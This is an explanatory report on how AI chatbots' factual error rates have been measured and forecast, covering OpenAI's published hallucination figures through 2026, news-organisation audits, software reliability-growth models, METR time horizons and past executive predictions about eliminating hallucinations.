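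Moving a series of results to a new scale in this way is called rebasing, and it can mislead anyone who compares old figures with new ones. From GPT-5 in August to GPT-5.2 in December, the share of wrong claims would seem to fall from 4.5% to 0.8%, a cut of 82%, while the share of responses with a major error would seem to rise from 4.8% to 5.8%. With both models on the December scale, GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5 by 27% for wrong claims and 21% for responses with a major error.

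OpenAI also publishes hallucination rates and other results on a web page called the safety evaluations hub. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* says the page should be updated regularly. Regular updates would produce a continuous series only if OpenAI kept the test fixed or reran old models whenever it changed the test.

### Releases that made more errors

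The clearest early setback was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. On PersonQA, it answered 59% of questions correctly and 33% wrongly. Its predecessor, o1, answered 47% correctly and 16% wrongly. If these are shares of all questions, as in OpenAI's SimpleQA results, o1 declined to answer 37% and o3 declined 8%.

For every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. The additional right answers may reflect greater knowledge or just more successful guessing, but the error rate on attempted questions also rose, from 25% to 36%. Under a scoring rule that gives one point for a right answer, o3 scores higher than o1 only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.7 points.

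OpenAI said o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more false ones. It said it needed more research to understand why. The smaller o4-mini, released with o3, did worse still, at 36% right and 48% wrong. OpenAI expected this because small models have less world knowledge.

An update can also reduce accuracy while improving something else. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI says the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. On SimpleQA, the model's accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%.

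If OpenAI used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, a three-point rise is nearly three standard errors, even without pairing the results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The decline is still small, and many users would probably accept it in exchange for much better responses in a crisis. But someone who used ChatGPT only to look up facts would have been slightly better off with the August version.

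GPT-5.1 then did worse than GPT-5 on both of OpenAI's measures. The share of claims that were wrong rose from 1.1% to 1.5%, and the share of responses with a major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8%. Aigazine reports that OpenAI used thousands of prompts. With about 2,500 or more, the increase in responses with a major error would be statistically significant even without pairing the two models' responses to each prompt.

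This setback made the next release's improvement look larger. GPT-5.2 cut the share of responses with a major error by 34% compared with GPT-5.1, from 8.8% to 5.8%, but half of that drop only returned the rate to GPT-5's level. Aigazine describes the improvement as roughly 30% to 40%, which is about right compared with GPT-5.1 but too high compared with GPT-5.

### The October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna

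The decline in GPT-6 Luna happened within one month and under one model name. OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT's free and Go plans on 7 October 2026, the day it published the system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). On 29 October it released a revised version meant to give shorter answers with less flattery. People who use ChatGPT without logging in also got the revised version, while Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after they use up their GPT-6 messages.

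According to Infobae, OpenAI reported in an addendum to the system card that the revised version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six measures. But its rates were lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. A free user would therefore have seen the error rate fall at the start of October, then rise part of the way back at the end of the month.

Infobae doesn't list the six measures. In August, OpenAI reported two rates, one for claims and one for responses, on each of three prompt sets, which also makes six. OpenAI shows the new results only in a chart, with no figures in the text, so Infobae couldn't report how large the increases were.

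The six increases are weaker evidence of improvement than six independent results would be, because the claim rate and the response rate on each prompt set use the same answers and will usually move together. If the two versions were equally good, six independent results would all rise by chance once in 64 tries. If the two rates on each prompt set always moved together, there would be only three independent results, and all three would rise by chance once in eight tries.

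The revised version did worse on all of OpenAI's HealthBench tests, which score answers to health questions, and on MentalHealthBench, which covers mental health situations. These results make chance a less likely explanation.

| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
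| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The standard error for the new version's MentalHealthBench score is about 0.97 points. If the old version's score has the same standard error, the fall of 3.05 points is 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, just enough to be statistically significant.

The average answer, apparently on HealthBench, also became 12% shorter, falling from 3,361 characters to 2,970. Longer answers can score higher on HealthBench because they have more chances to cover what the graders look for, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. In August the adjustment was 2.99 points per 500 characters. If OpenAI used the same adjustment in October, the unadjusted score fell from about 58.5 to 54.0. The shorter answers account for roughly half of that fall, and the rest remains after the adjustment.

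Shorter answers could have raised the error rate per claim without adding any errors. If an answer makes 20 claims and one is wrong, its error rate is 5%. Leaving out two of the correct claims raises the rate to 5.6%. But cutting correct claims can't increase the share of responses with an error. If that share was among the six measures, the revised version made errors in more of its responses.

The 29 October update may still be worthwhile for some users despite its lower accuracy. It saves time for readers who want a quick answer, and less flattery could make the model more honest in other ways. But Infobae cites Mixed, a site that covers AI, as noting that OpenAI gave no comparative results for the reduction in flattery, so outsiders can see that accuracy fell but not how much users gained in return.

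### How large the gains of 2026 were

OpenAI reported three large gains in 2026 for its main ChatGPT models. AI Tools Verified's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026) dates the first announcement to 5 May. The second came about three months later, in August, and the third about seven weeks after that, in September.

All three announcements included a result for conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in these than GPT-5.3 Instant. GPT-5.6 Sol then cut errors by roughly 60%, and GPT-6 Sol by about half. Multiplying the shares that remain after each step (0.627 × 0.4 × 0.5) gives 0.125, which would be a cut of about 87% from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-6 Sol.

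This calculation assumes that each comparison starts with the model that ended the previous one, which may be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol had at least two versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the July release, and a different version went into ChatGPT's ordinary chats on 6 August. The 60% cut applies to the August version. GPT-6 Sol first appeared in Codex and ChatGPT Work, where people had been using the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI used the July version as the baseline for GPT-6 Sol, the assumption is false.

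Test settings may also differ. In August, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort available in the product, because most people use that setting. The September results covered several effort levels. At higher effort, GPT-6 Luna matched GPT-5.6 Sol at about one-hundredth of the cost, according to Help Net Security. Comparing a new model at high effort with an old one at low effort would combine the gain from the new model with the gain from extra reasoning.

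The flagged conversations also favour newer models, because they contain the mistakes of older ones. In the earlier invented example of two equally accurate models with different blind spots, errors also fell 87%, from 460 to 60. This objection applies less to OpenAI's August result, because GPT-5.6 Sol also improved on two sets that didn't come from flagged errors.

OpenAI's later system cards may make this check harder. The hallucination sections of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the 7 October card and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026, on GPT-6.1 Terra) each have only one subsection, which covers cases flagged by users. If OpenAI stops reporting results for the other two sets, outsiders will have less evidence that its gains extend beyond known failures.

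Gains also differ by subject. GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52.5% on high-stakes prompts but 37.3% on flagged conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna improved by over 60% on high-stakes prompts and half that elsewhere. People asking about medicine, law or finance may therefore have seen much more improvement than those asking about other subjects, though OpenAI chose only difficult prompts in these fields.

### Audits by news organizations

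In February 2025 the BBC published an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity that did not rely on the companies' prompts or graders. BBC journalists asked the four assistants 100 questions about the news and judged the answers. They found significant problems in 51% of answers. Among the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published a larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a major accuracy problem in 20%.

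The second audit covered many more countries and languages than the first, so the change from 51% to 45% doesn't measure progress. The BBC's own results from the two rounds are a fairer comparison, and they showed some improvement, though errors remained common. The 45% also includes answers with poor sourcing or missing context, so it isn't an error rate in OpenAI's sense.

These audits can find errors that a test of permanent facts, such as SimpleQA, would miss. In the second audit, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope months after his death. A model with better recall of its training data could make the same mistake unless it searched for recent news.

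Both audits predate the models that OpenAI released in 2026, so they are not evidence for or against its latest claims. Repeating the second audit with the same broadcasters and similar questions would give a better comparison, but it would still be hard to tell whether any improvement came from a better model, better search or an easier month of news.

### Knowledge, abstention and shorter answers

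A model can make fewer errors because it has more knowledge, even if it is no more likely to abstain when it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the AA-Omniscience test, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 53% of the questions correctly in November 2025, compared with 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the questions they didn't get right, both models answered 88% incorrectly instead of abstaining. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 55% of all questions to 41%.

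That gain didn't extend to every kind of factual task. On Google's FACTS suite, the same change of model raised the score for using web search but lowered the score for staying faithful to a supplied document. Greater knowledge may even hurt performance on the second task, because the model has more outside facts it could add to its answer.

More abstention can reduce errors without any increase in knowledge, as it did for gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. From o1 to o3, by contrast, knowledge increased and abstention fell sharply.

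It matters to users whether a model makes fewer errors because it has learned more facts or because it declines to answer more often. Learning more facts gives users more correct answers. When the model declines, they have to look up the answer elsewhere, which is better only if the model would otherwise have made a mistake they wouldn't have noticed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* credits the two models' factuality partly to training methods similar to those used for GPT-6 Astra, but this doesn't show how much came from knowledge and how much from caution.

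Shorter answers are another possible cause. In the August 2026 health tests, the average HealthBench answer was 1,922 characters for GPT-5.5 Instant, 1,514 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,567 for GPT-5.6 Luna. That is about 320 words for GPT-5.5 Instant and 250 for Sol. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of unsupported claims in GPT-4o's biographies rose from 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at 500. If the same pattern applied here, Sol's shorter answers would lower its error rate per claim by roughly 9%, a small part of the reported 60% reduction.

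The effect on whole responses would be larger, because a shorter response also contains fewer claims. Together, the two effects would reduce errors per response by about 28% for Sol and 25% for Luna. Length could explain less than half of Sol's improvement, but most of Luna's 30% improvement on two of the prompt sets, if that figure refers to responses. The estimate is uncertain because answers to other kinds of question may be longer. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions, both new models wrote slightly longer answers than GPT-5.5 Instant.

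GPT-6 Luna's improvement since August is harder to attribute to shorter answers. Even after the 29 October update, its HealthBench answers averaged 2,970 characters, nearly twice the length of GPT-5.6 Luna's. If its answers to the factuality prompts were also longer, it made fewer errors despite having more opportunities to make them.

OpenAI could largely settle whether a drop in errors reflects better accuracy or just fewer claims by publishing the number of correct claims per response, as it did for GPT-5 in August 2025. If a new model makes half as many errors and just as many correct claims, users still get as much correct information, but if correct claims also fall by half, the model may only be making fewer claims overall.

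## Why a falling error rate does not give a date

Suppose a laboratory tests its model every six months and finds error rates of 12%, 6% and 3%. If the rate goes on halving every six months, it will reach 0.1% about 41 months after the first test:

6 × log₂(12 ÷ 0.1) = 41.4 months

That looks like a date for three nines, but it depends on assumptions that three test results can't check.

### A halving curve and a curve with a floor

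A curve that levels off at 1% fits the same results almost as well:

error rate = 1% + 11% × 0.44^(months ÷ 6)

| Months after the first test | Halving curve | Curve with a 1% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| 12 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 18 | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 24 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 42 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

On the second curve, the error rate never falls to 0.1%. The laboratory would need about 140,000 prompts to tell the two curves apart at month 12 with 80% power. By month 18 about 7,000 would be enough, but it would still be hard to rule out a curve with a floor of 0.3%, which also never reaches 0.1%.

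A measured error rate can level off above zero because of the test or because of the model, and the curve looks the same in both cases. Faulty reference answers and a grader's false alarms keep the measured rate up while the model continues to improve. The model's true error rate can also level off, and the lower bound that Kalai and colleagues proved gives one reason to expect this in models that always answer from memory.

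Even if the error rate has no floor, the halvings may slow down because each one takes more resources than the last. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord said that halving the remaining error takes about a million times as much computing power. He was describing a general scaling relationship rather than the share of claims that are wrong, and developers can also reduce factual errors with web search or better training methods. But if the first two halvings came from more computing power, the third could take much longer.

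The same problem arises with real data. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's results and found that all four fit about equally well. The table gives the average date on which each curve reaches a 50% success rate for tasks of two lengths.

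| Shape of the curve | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating growth | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The three curves that keep rising give dates that differ by ten months for one-month tasks and by more than two and a half years for 125-year tasks, so extrapolation is more useful over short distances. Moss adds that the real uncertainty is wider than the calculated ranges, because the analysis treats METR's estimates of human working time as exact.

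### Faults that surface rarely

Software engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. They test a program and fix each fault that causes a failure, and failures become rarer. They then fit a reliability growth model to the record of failures to predict when the failure rate will be low enough for release.

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest in 1972. Their model assumes that a program starts with N faults and that each adds the same amount, φ, to the failure rate. After i fixes, the rate is

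φ × (N − i)

A program with 50 faults, each causing a failure in one run in 1,000, fails in about 5% of runs. After its developers fix 49 of them, it fails in 0.1% of runs. Under the model, the expected waits before each failure add up to about 3,500 runs for the first 49 fixes. At 1,000 runs a day, the program would reach the 0.1% failure rate in about three and a half days.

Goel and Okumoto's model, from 1979, treats failures as random events that become steadily less frequent. The expected number of failures by time t is a(1 − e^(−bt)), where a is the total that would ever occur and b is the speed at which testing finds them. The failure rate is then

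a × b × e^(−bt)

which halves at regular intervals, like the first curve above. The regular halving is an assumption of the model, so a good fit to early data doesn't prove that it will last.

Both models assume that developers remove each fault immediately without adding new ones, that the tests resemble real use, and that all faults are equally likely to surface. But Adams (1984), in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, found that roughly a third of the faults in IBM's software were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running on one machine. Most of the benefit of preventive fixes came from fixing a few faults that surfaced often, which users found early. Some fixes also introduced new faults.

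Rare faults can make early progress misleading. Suppose a program has ten common faults, each causing a failure once in 1,000 runs, and 1,000 rare faults, each causing a failure once in a million runs. Its developers fix every fault as soon as it causes a failure.

| Runs so far | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10% |
| 1,000 | 0.47% |
| 2,000 | 0.24% |
| 5,000 | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 0.09% |
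| 1,000,000 | 0.04% |
| 2,300,000 | 0.01% |

Over the first 2,000 runs, the developers see the rate roughly halve every 1,000 runs. If that trend continued, the rate would reach 0.01% after about 6,600 runs. It takes 2.3 million, because by then almost every remaining failure comes from a fault they have little chance of seeing.

A language model's errors about obscure subjects resemble these rare faults. Few people ask about any one local court ruling or little-known scientist, but there are many such subjects. Progress on popular topics can therefore lower the error rate quickly at first while giving little indication of how long the remaining errors will take to fix.

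The analogy also fails because a language model has no list of separate faults for engineers to fix one at a time. Its knowledge is spread across billions of numbers, and retraining changes many of them at once. Correcting one kind of error can bring back another, which neither growth model allows for. The October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna raised error rates that earlier work had lowered.

Retraining can also work better than fixing faults one by one. If a model learns to decline to answer questions about subjects it barely knows, it may avoid thousands of errors that no tester saw. The error rate can therefore fall or rise suddenly, and neither change can be predicted from a smooth curve.

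### Better systems get harder tasks

Rabanser and colleagues point out that classical reliability engineering requires knowing the mix of demands a system will face. For AI agents that mix isn't known, because they can encounter web pages, tools and instructions that their designers didn't list.

The mix of questions can also change because the system has improved. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes this year may ask it to prepare a tax return next year. In the invented example below, a new model makes half as many errors on both easy and hard questions, and its users respond by asking more hard ones.

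| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on easy questions | 1% | 0.5% |
| Error rate on hard questions | 20% | 10% |
| Share of questions that are hard | 10% | 30% |
| Overall error rate | 2.9% | 3.35% |

With the old mix of questions, the new model's overall error rate would have been 1.45%. The rate rises instead because hard questions have tripled. The overall improvement disappears once hard questions make up about 25% of the total.

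A laboratory that used a fixed prompt set would correctly report that errors had halved, while one that sampled its production traffic would correctly report that they had risen. The model has become twice as reliable for a person who still asks only easy questions, but slightly less reliable for the company that answers users' complaints. The person and the company would give different dates for reaching a 1% error rate, and the company might never reach it if its users kept moving on to harder work.

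How much this happens in practice is uncertain. OpenAI's published error rates can't show it, because the company chose difficult prompts. A business can prevent it by limiting a system to one narrow job, which makes a date easier to estimate.

The conditions an agent works in can change even if its users don't. Rabanser and colleagues note that organizations move their databases, revise their documents and change the format in which their software returns data. Because such changes can make an agent less reliable, they recommend repeating the same evaluation at regular intervals.

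### The level that each use requires

Even if the halving curve that starts at 12% were exactly right and the mix of questions never changed, reliable AI would have no single arrival date, because the date depends on how many errors a user can accept.

| Acceptable error rate | Months after the first test |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 |
| 1% | 22 |
| 0.1% | 41 |
| 0.01% | 61 |
| 0.001% | 81 |

Each extra nine of accuracy, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about 20 months, so the wait depends on how accurate the model must be for a given use. Someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz could use it almost at once, while a hospital that wanted unsupervised answers about drug doses might wait more than six years.

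The acceptable error rate also depends on whether anyone checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between systems that assist a person and systems that act alone. They argue that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable without supervision. They think this helps explain why programming assistants became popular despite their mistakes, since a programmer can review the code before using it.

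A dispute with Air Canada shows what can happen when no one checks a chatbot's answers. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket, and the airline refused his claim. A tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot's answer and ordered it to pay damages.

Human review lowers the reliability a model needs, but only while reviewers stay alert. If a model makes errors in 5% of its answers and a reviewer catches 90% of them, 0.5% of answers go out wrong. If a new model makes errors in only 1% of its answers, but the reviewer, who now rarely finds any, catches just 40% of them, the share that goes out wrong rises to 0.6%, even though the model makes a fifth as many errors.

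### Errors over many steps

Many tasks consist of a series of steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a task with 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, the system must fail on no more than about one step in 10,000.

The same arithmetic can be encouraging. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps a system can complete with a success rate of s if each step succeeds with probability p:

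number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a system has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing a 138-step task, so a gain of half a percentage point doubles the length of task it can complete. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress seem to slow down while the achievable task length is still growing exponentially.

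Small gains in accuracy can greatly increase the number of steps a system can complete without an error. This is a good reason not to dismiss them, but it also makes dates harder to estimate. A test of about 2,000 independent steps might put a system's accuracy at 99.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 99.2% to 99.8%. At the low end of that interval, the system would have a 50% chance of completing 86 steps without an error. At the high end, it would have the same chance of completing 346.

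The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that the system never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a simple task. Each model received a list of words with a number attached to each, and had to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, yet by turn 15 Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group they tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The model was nearly perfect on the first turn, above the constant accuracy of about 95% per turn that would produce this result, so its accuracy must have fallen as it went on.

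Sinha and colleagues tested why accuracy fell over a long conversation by editing the record of earlier turns. When they replaced the model's past answers with correct ones, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the conversation was partly responsible. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and found that larger models without step-by-step reasoning also showed it.

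Models that reason before answering did avoid it, and they also completed many more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100. GPT-5 completed over 2,100, and Claude Sonnet 4 came second with 432. Adding numbers is much simpler than research or legal work, so these counts don't carry over to such tasks. But they show that one change in method can increase the length of task a model can complete far more than a smooth trend would suggest.

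It isn't clear how far self-conditioning applies to factual writing, since a false opening sentence did not make later errors more likely in the biographies in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. But a single false sentence may be too little to have a visible effect.

Self-correction has the opposite effect. If a system that makes mistakes in 1% of steps detects and corrects half of them, its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 37% to 61%. If it corrects nine in ten, the rate rises to 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes. The remaining errors may be the hardest to catch, because a second check doesn't reveal mistakes the system can't detect.

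### Time horizons at different success rates

METR's time horizons show how a model's success rate declines as tasks get longer. The original suite had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning. METR estimates how long each task would take a skilled person and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, according to that curve. The 80% horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

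Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the decline. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. This chance is called the hazard, and if it is constant, the agent's success rate falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. For any other success rate p, the horizon is

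50% horizon × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

| Success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 1/3 |
| 90% | About 1/7 |
| 99% | About 1/70 |
| 99.9% | About 1/700 |

A model that completes half of its one-hour tasks would therefore complete 99% of tasks only if they took a person less than a minute. At the time, METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months. At that pace, Ord estimated, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, and each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take two more years. Moss later estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, which would shorten those two years to about 14 months.

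Ord's model fitted the early data reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise.

Claude Opus 4.5 was a much worse fit for a constant hazard. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon on the original suite as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, about one-eleventh as long. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

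Noise could explain part of the gap. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, puts the lower end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 1 hour 49 minutes. If that were the true value, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the measured 27 minutes. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) later released a new suite of 228 tasks, with 31 of that length, to narrow the interval for recent models.

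Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard is constant by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task. The hazard is constant if the curve's shape parameter, k, is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. On this evidence, a system that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail, and this effect is stronger for people than for models.

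Hamilton's results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he concluded that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. This makes long tasks look easier than in his first model, but very high success rates on short tasks look harder. The next table uses METR's two figures for Opus 4.5 to extend three curves to the model's 99% horizon. The log-logistic curve is the type METR uses.

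| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, fitted to the 50% horizon | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Log-logistic, fitted to both horizons | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Weibull, fitted to both horizons | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds |

The two lower curves agree exactly at 50% and 80%, but one gives a 99% horizon nearly three times as long as the other's. Ord reports a 20-fold difference when the curves are fitted to all the data instead of two points. Hamilton found that neither type of curve fitted clearly better, and estimated that telling them apart would take more than 10,000 easy tasks. Ord therefore calls the 99% horizon deeply uncertain, although much useful work requires 99% reliability.

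Even the 80% horizon is disputed. Moss argued that METR's figures were about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the hardest ones pull down the average. A reply below the article gave three estimates for one model, probably Opus 4.5. METR's was 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and 5 minutes for a task chosen at random. Moss conceded that he had misdescribed METR's method. A statistician who works with METR had obtained 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Part of the disagreement is about how long the tasks take people, since people had completed only about five of the 30 longest.

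The horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore warns that a system may still be unable to do some jobs that take people much less than an hour, even if its headline horizon is longer.

### Whether the hazard really falls

A falling hazard, meaning that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has worked on a task without failing, would help anyone who wants to give agents long tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't establish that the hazard falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern.

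If an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and eight hours on the other half, and the hazard is constant within every task, it will succeed on 58% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. The second hour seems much safer than the first, because the success rate is 58% for the first hour and 77% (45% divided by 58%) for the second. This difference arises because nearly all of the successes at two hours come from the easier kind of task, not because the agent improves as it works.

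Zhao's solution is to run the same task more than once. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. If two successes on the one-hour task are more likely than one success on the two-hour task, the hazard is rising. Applied to METR's records of individual runs, this method gave no evidence that the hazard falls during a task for any model. It suggested that the hazard rises for the five leading models in the original suite.

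The second finding is less secure. In the newer suite, it held for only three of the five leading models that Zhao could test with runs from separate batches. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the tasks that people had timed, it held for none of ten models. The method also assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, which the data can't confirm. Zhao, the preprint's only author, used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code and reports having checked the results. Running the same task at several lengths would be a better test.

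Whether the hazard rises or falls during a task affects what a developer should improve. If it rises because errors accumulate, better self-correction could let an agent complete much longer tasks. If it falls because some tasks are too hard for the agent, the agent needs new skills, and checking its work more often will achieve less.

### Success on every attempt

A time horizon measures success on one attempt, but a business may give an agent the same job every day. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task will succeed five times in a row on 59% of them, while one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest will succeed five times in a row on 90%. In a preprint cited by Zhao, Merlet Echavarría found that METR's 50% horizons become about 2.3 times shorter, on average, if the agent has to succeed four times out of four.

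Rabanser and colleagues had 15 models attempt tasks repeatedly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from two sets. The first, GAIA, had 165 tasks that required web browsing, work with files and reasoning over several steps. The second, from τ-bench, simulated an airline's customer service desk. The researchers used 26 of its original 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

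Each model attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of data and made software tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Models often failed a task that they had completed on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with failing tools, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. Their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they did not get better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

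Each set of tasks had only one software setup, and 26 airline tasks is a small sample. Five attempts also give only a rough measure of consistency. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score zero for consistent outcomes, but with five attempts it averages 0.2.

The scores are also designed to be independent of accuracy, so failures can keep falling while a score stays flat. If one version of an agent always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and the next always completes the same 90, both have perfectly consistent outcomes, although the second fails on only a quarter as many tasks.

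## How forecasts of reliable AI have fared

The heads of several AI companies have predicted when factual errors would stop being a serious problem, and some of their deadlines have passed. They usually called these errors "hallucinations", but they rarely defined the term and almost never named a test. Whether a forecast was right can therefore depend on how it is interpreted.

### Sam Altman's two years

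At a university in Delhi in June 2023, a professor asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about chatbots that invent ingredients in recipes. Altman said OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years. Something like that" (Fortune, 2023). Inquirer Technology's *AI hallucination problem* includes his next sentence: "But at that point we won't still talk about these." He was therefore predicting this improvement for some time between about December 2024 and June 2025.

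People were still talking about hallucinations on 4 June 2025, when the news site Axios published *Why AI is still making things up*. Two months earlier, OpenAI's o3 had given twice as many wrong answers as its predecessor on questions about people.

It is harder to say whether the problem was in "a much, much better place", because Altman named no test and no starting point. Biographies allow a rough comparison. In 2023, human graders found no support in Wikipedia for 42% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. For GPT-4o, a later model, an automatic grader found 9.5% of claims unsupported in 500-word biographies. The automatic grader could also search the web, and GPT-4o's biographies may have covered better-known people, so the true improvement was probably smaller than the gap between these figures. In February 2025, the BBC still found significant problems in 51% of chatbots' answers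 about the news.

Altman was probably right that accuracy would improve a good deal, but wrong that people would stop discussing it. Fortune described his answer as optimism, "if not an outright commitment", so treating it as a broken promise would be unfair.

### Mustafa Suleyman and the bet that nobody made

Also in June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". *AI gets accurate*, by Gordon Crovitz, reports that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied "Bet?" and that Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry, said he had offered to bet $25,000 and had received no reply. Marcus later wrote that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still goes wrong 20% of the time.

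Suleyman was wrong by the ordinary meaning of his words. The 20% definition is much more generous, since most people would not call errors largely eliminated if one answer in five contained one. That definition rests on Marcus's account of what Suleyman told him. "By 2025" could mean the start or the end of the year. The table uses the later date and compares the 20% level with results published between August and October 2025.

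| Measure | Error rate | Below 20%? |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, claims in production conversations | 4.5% | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking, responses with a major error | 4.8% | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking, responses with any error (calculated) | About 29% | No |
| gpt-5-thinking, SimpleQA questions without web search | 40% | No |
| AI assistants, news answers with a major accuracy problem | 20% | Borderline |
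| AI assistants, news answers with any significant problem | 45% | No |

Suleyman's forecast was right on two rows of the table and wrong on three. A bet would have required him and Marcus to choose a row in advance. Marcus also objected to the error rate itself, arguing that no provider of news or medical information can make things up 20% of the time.

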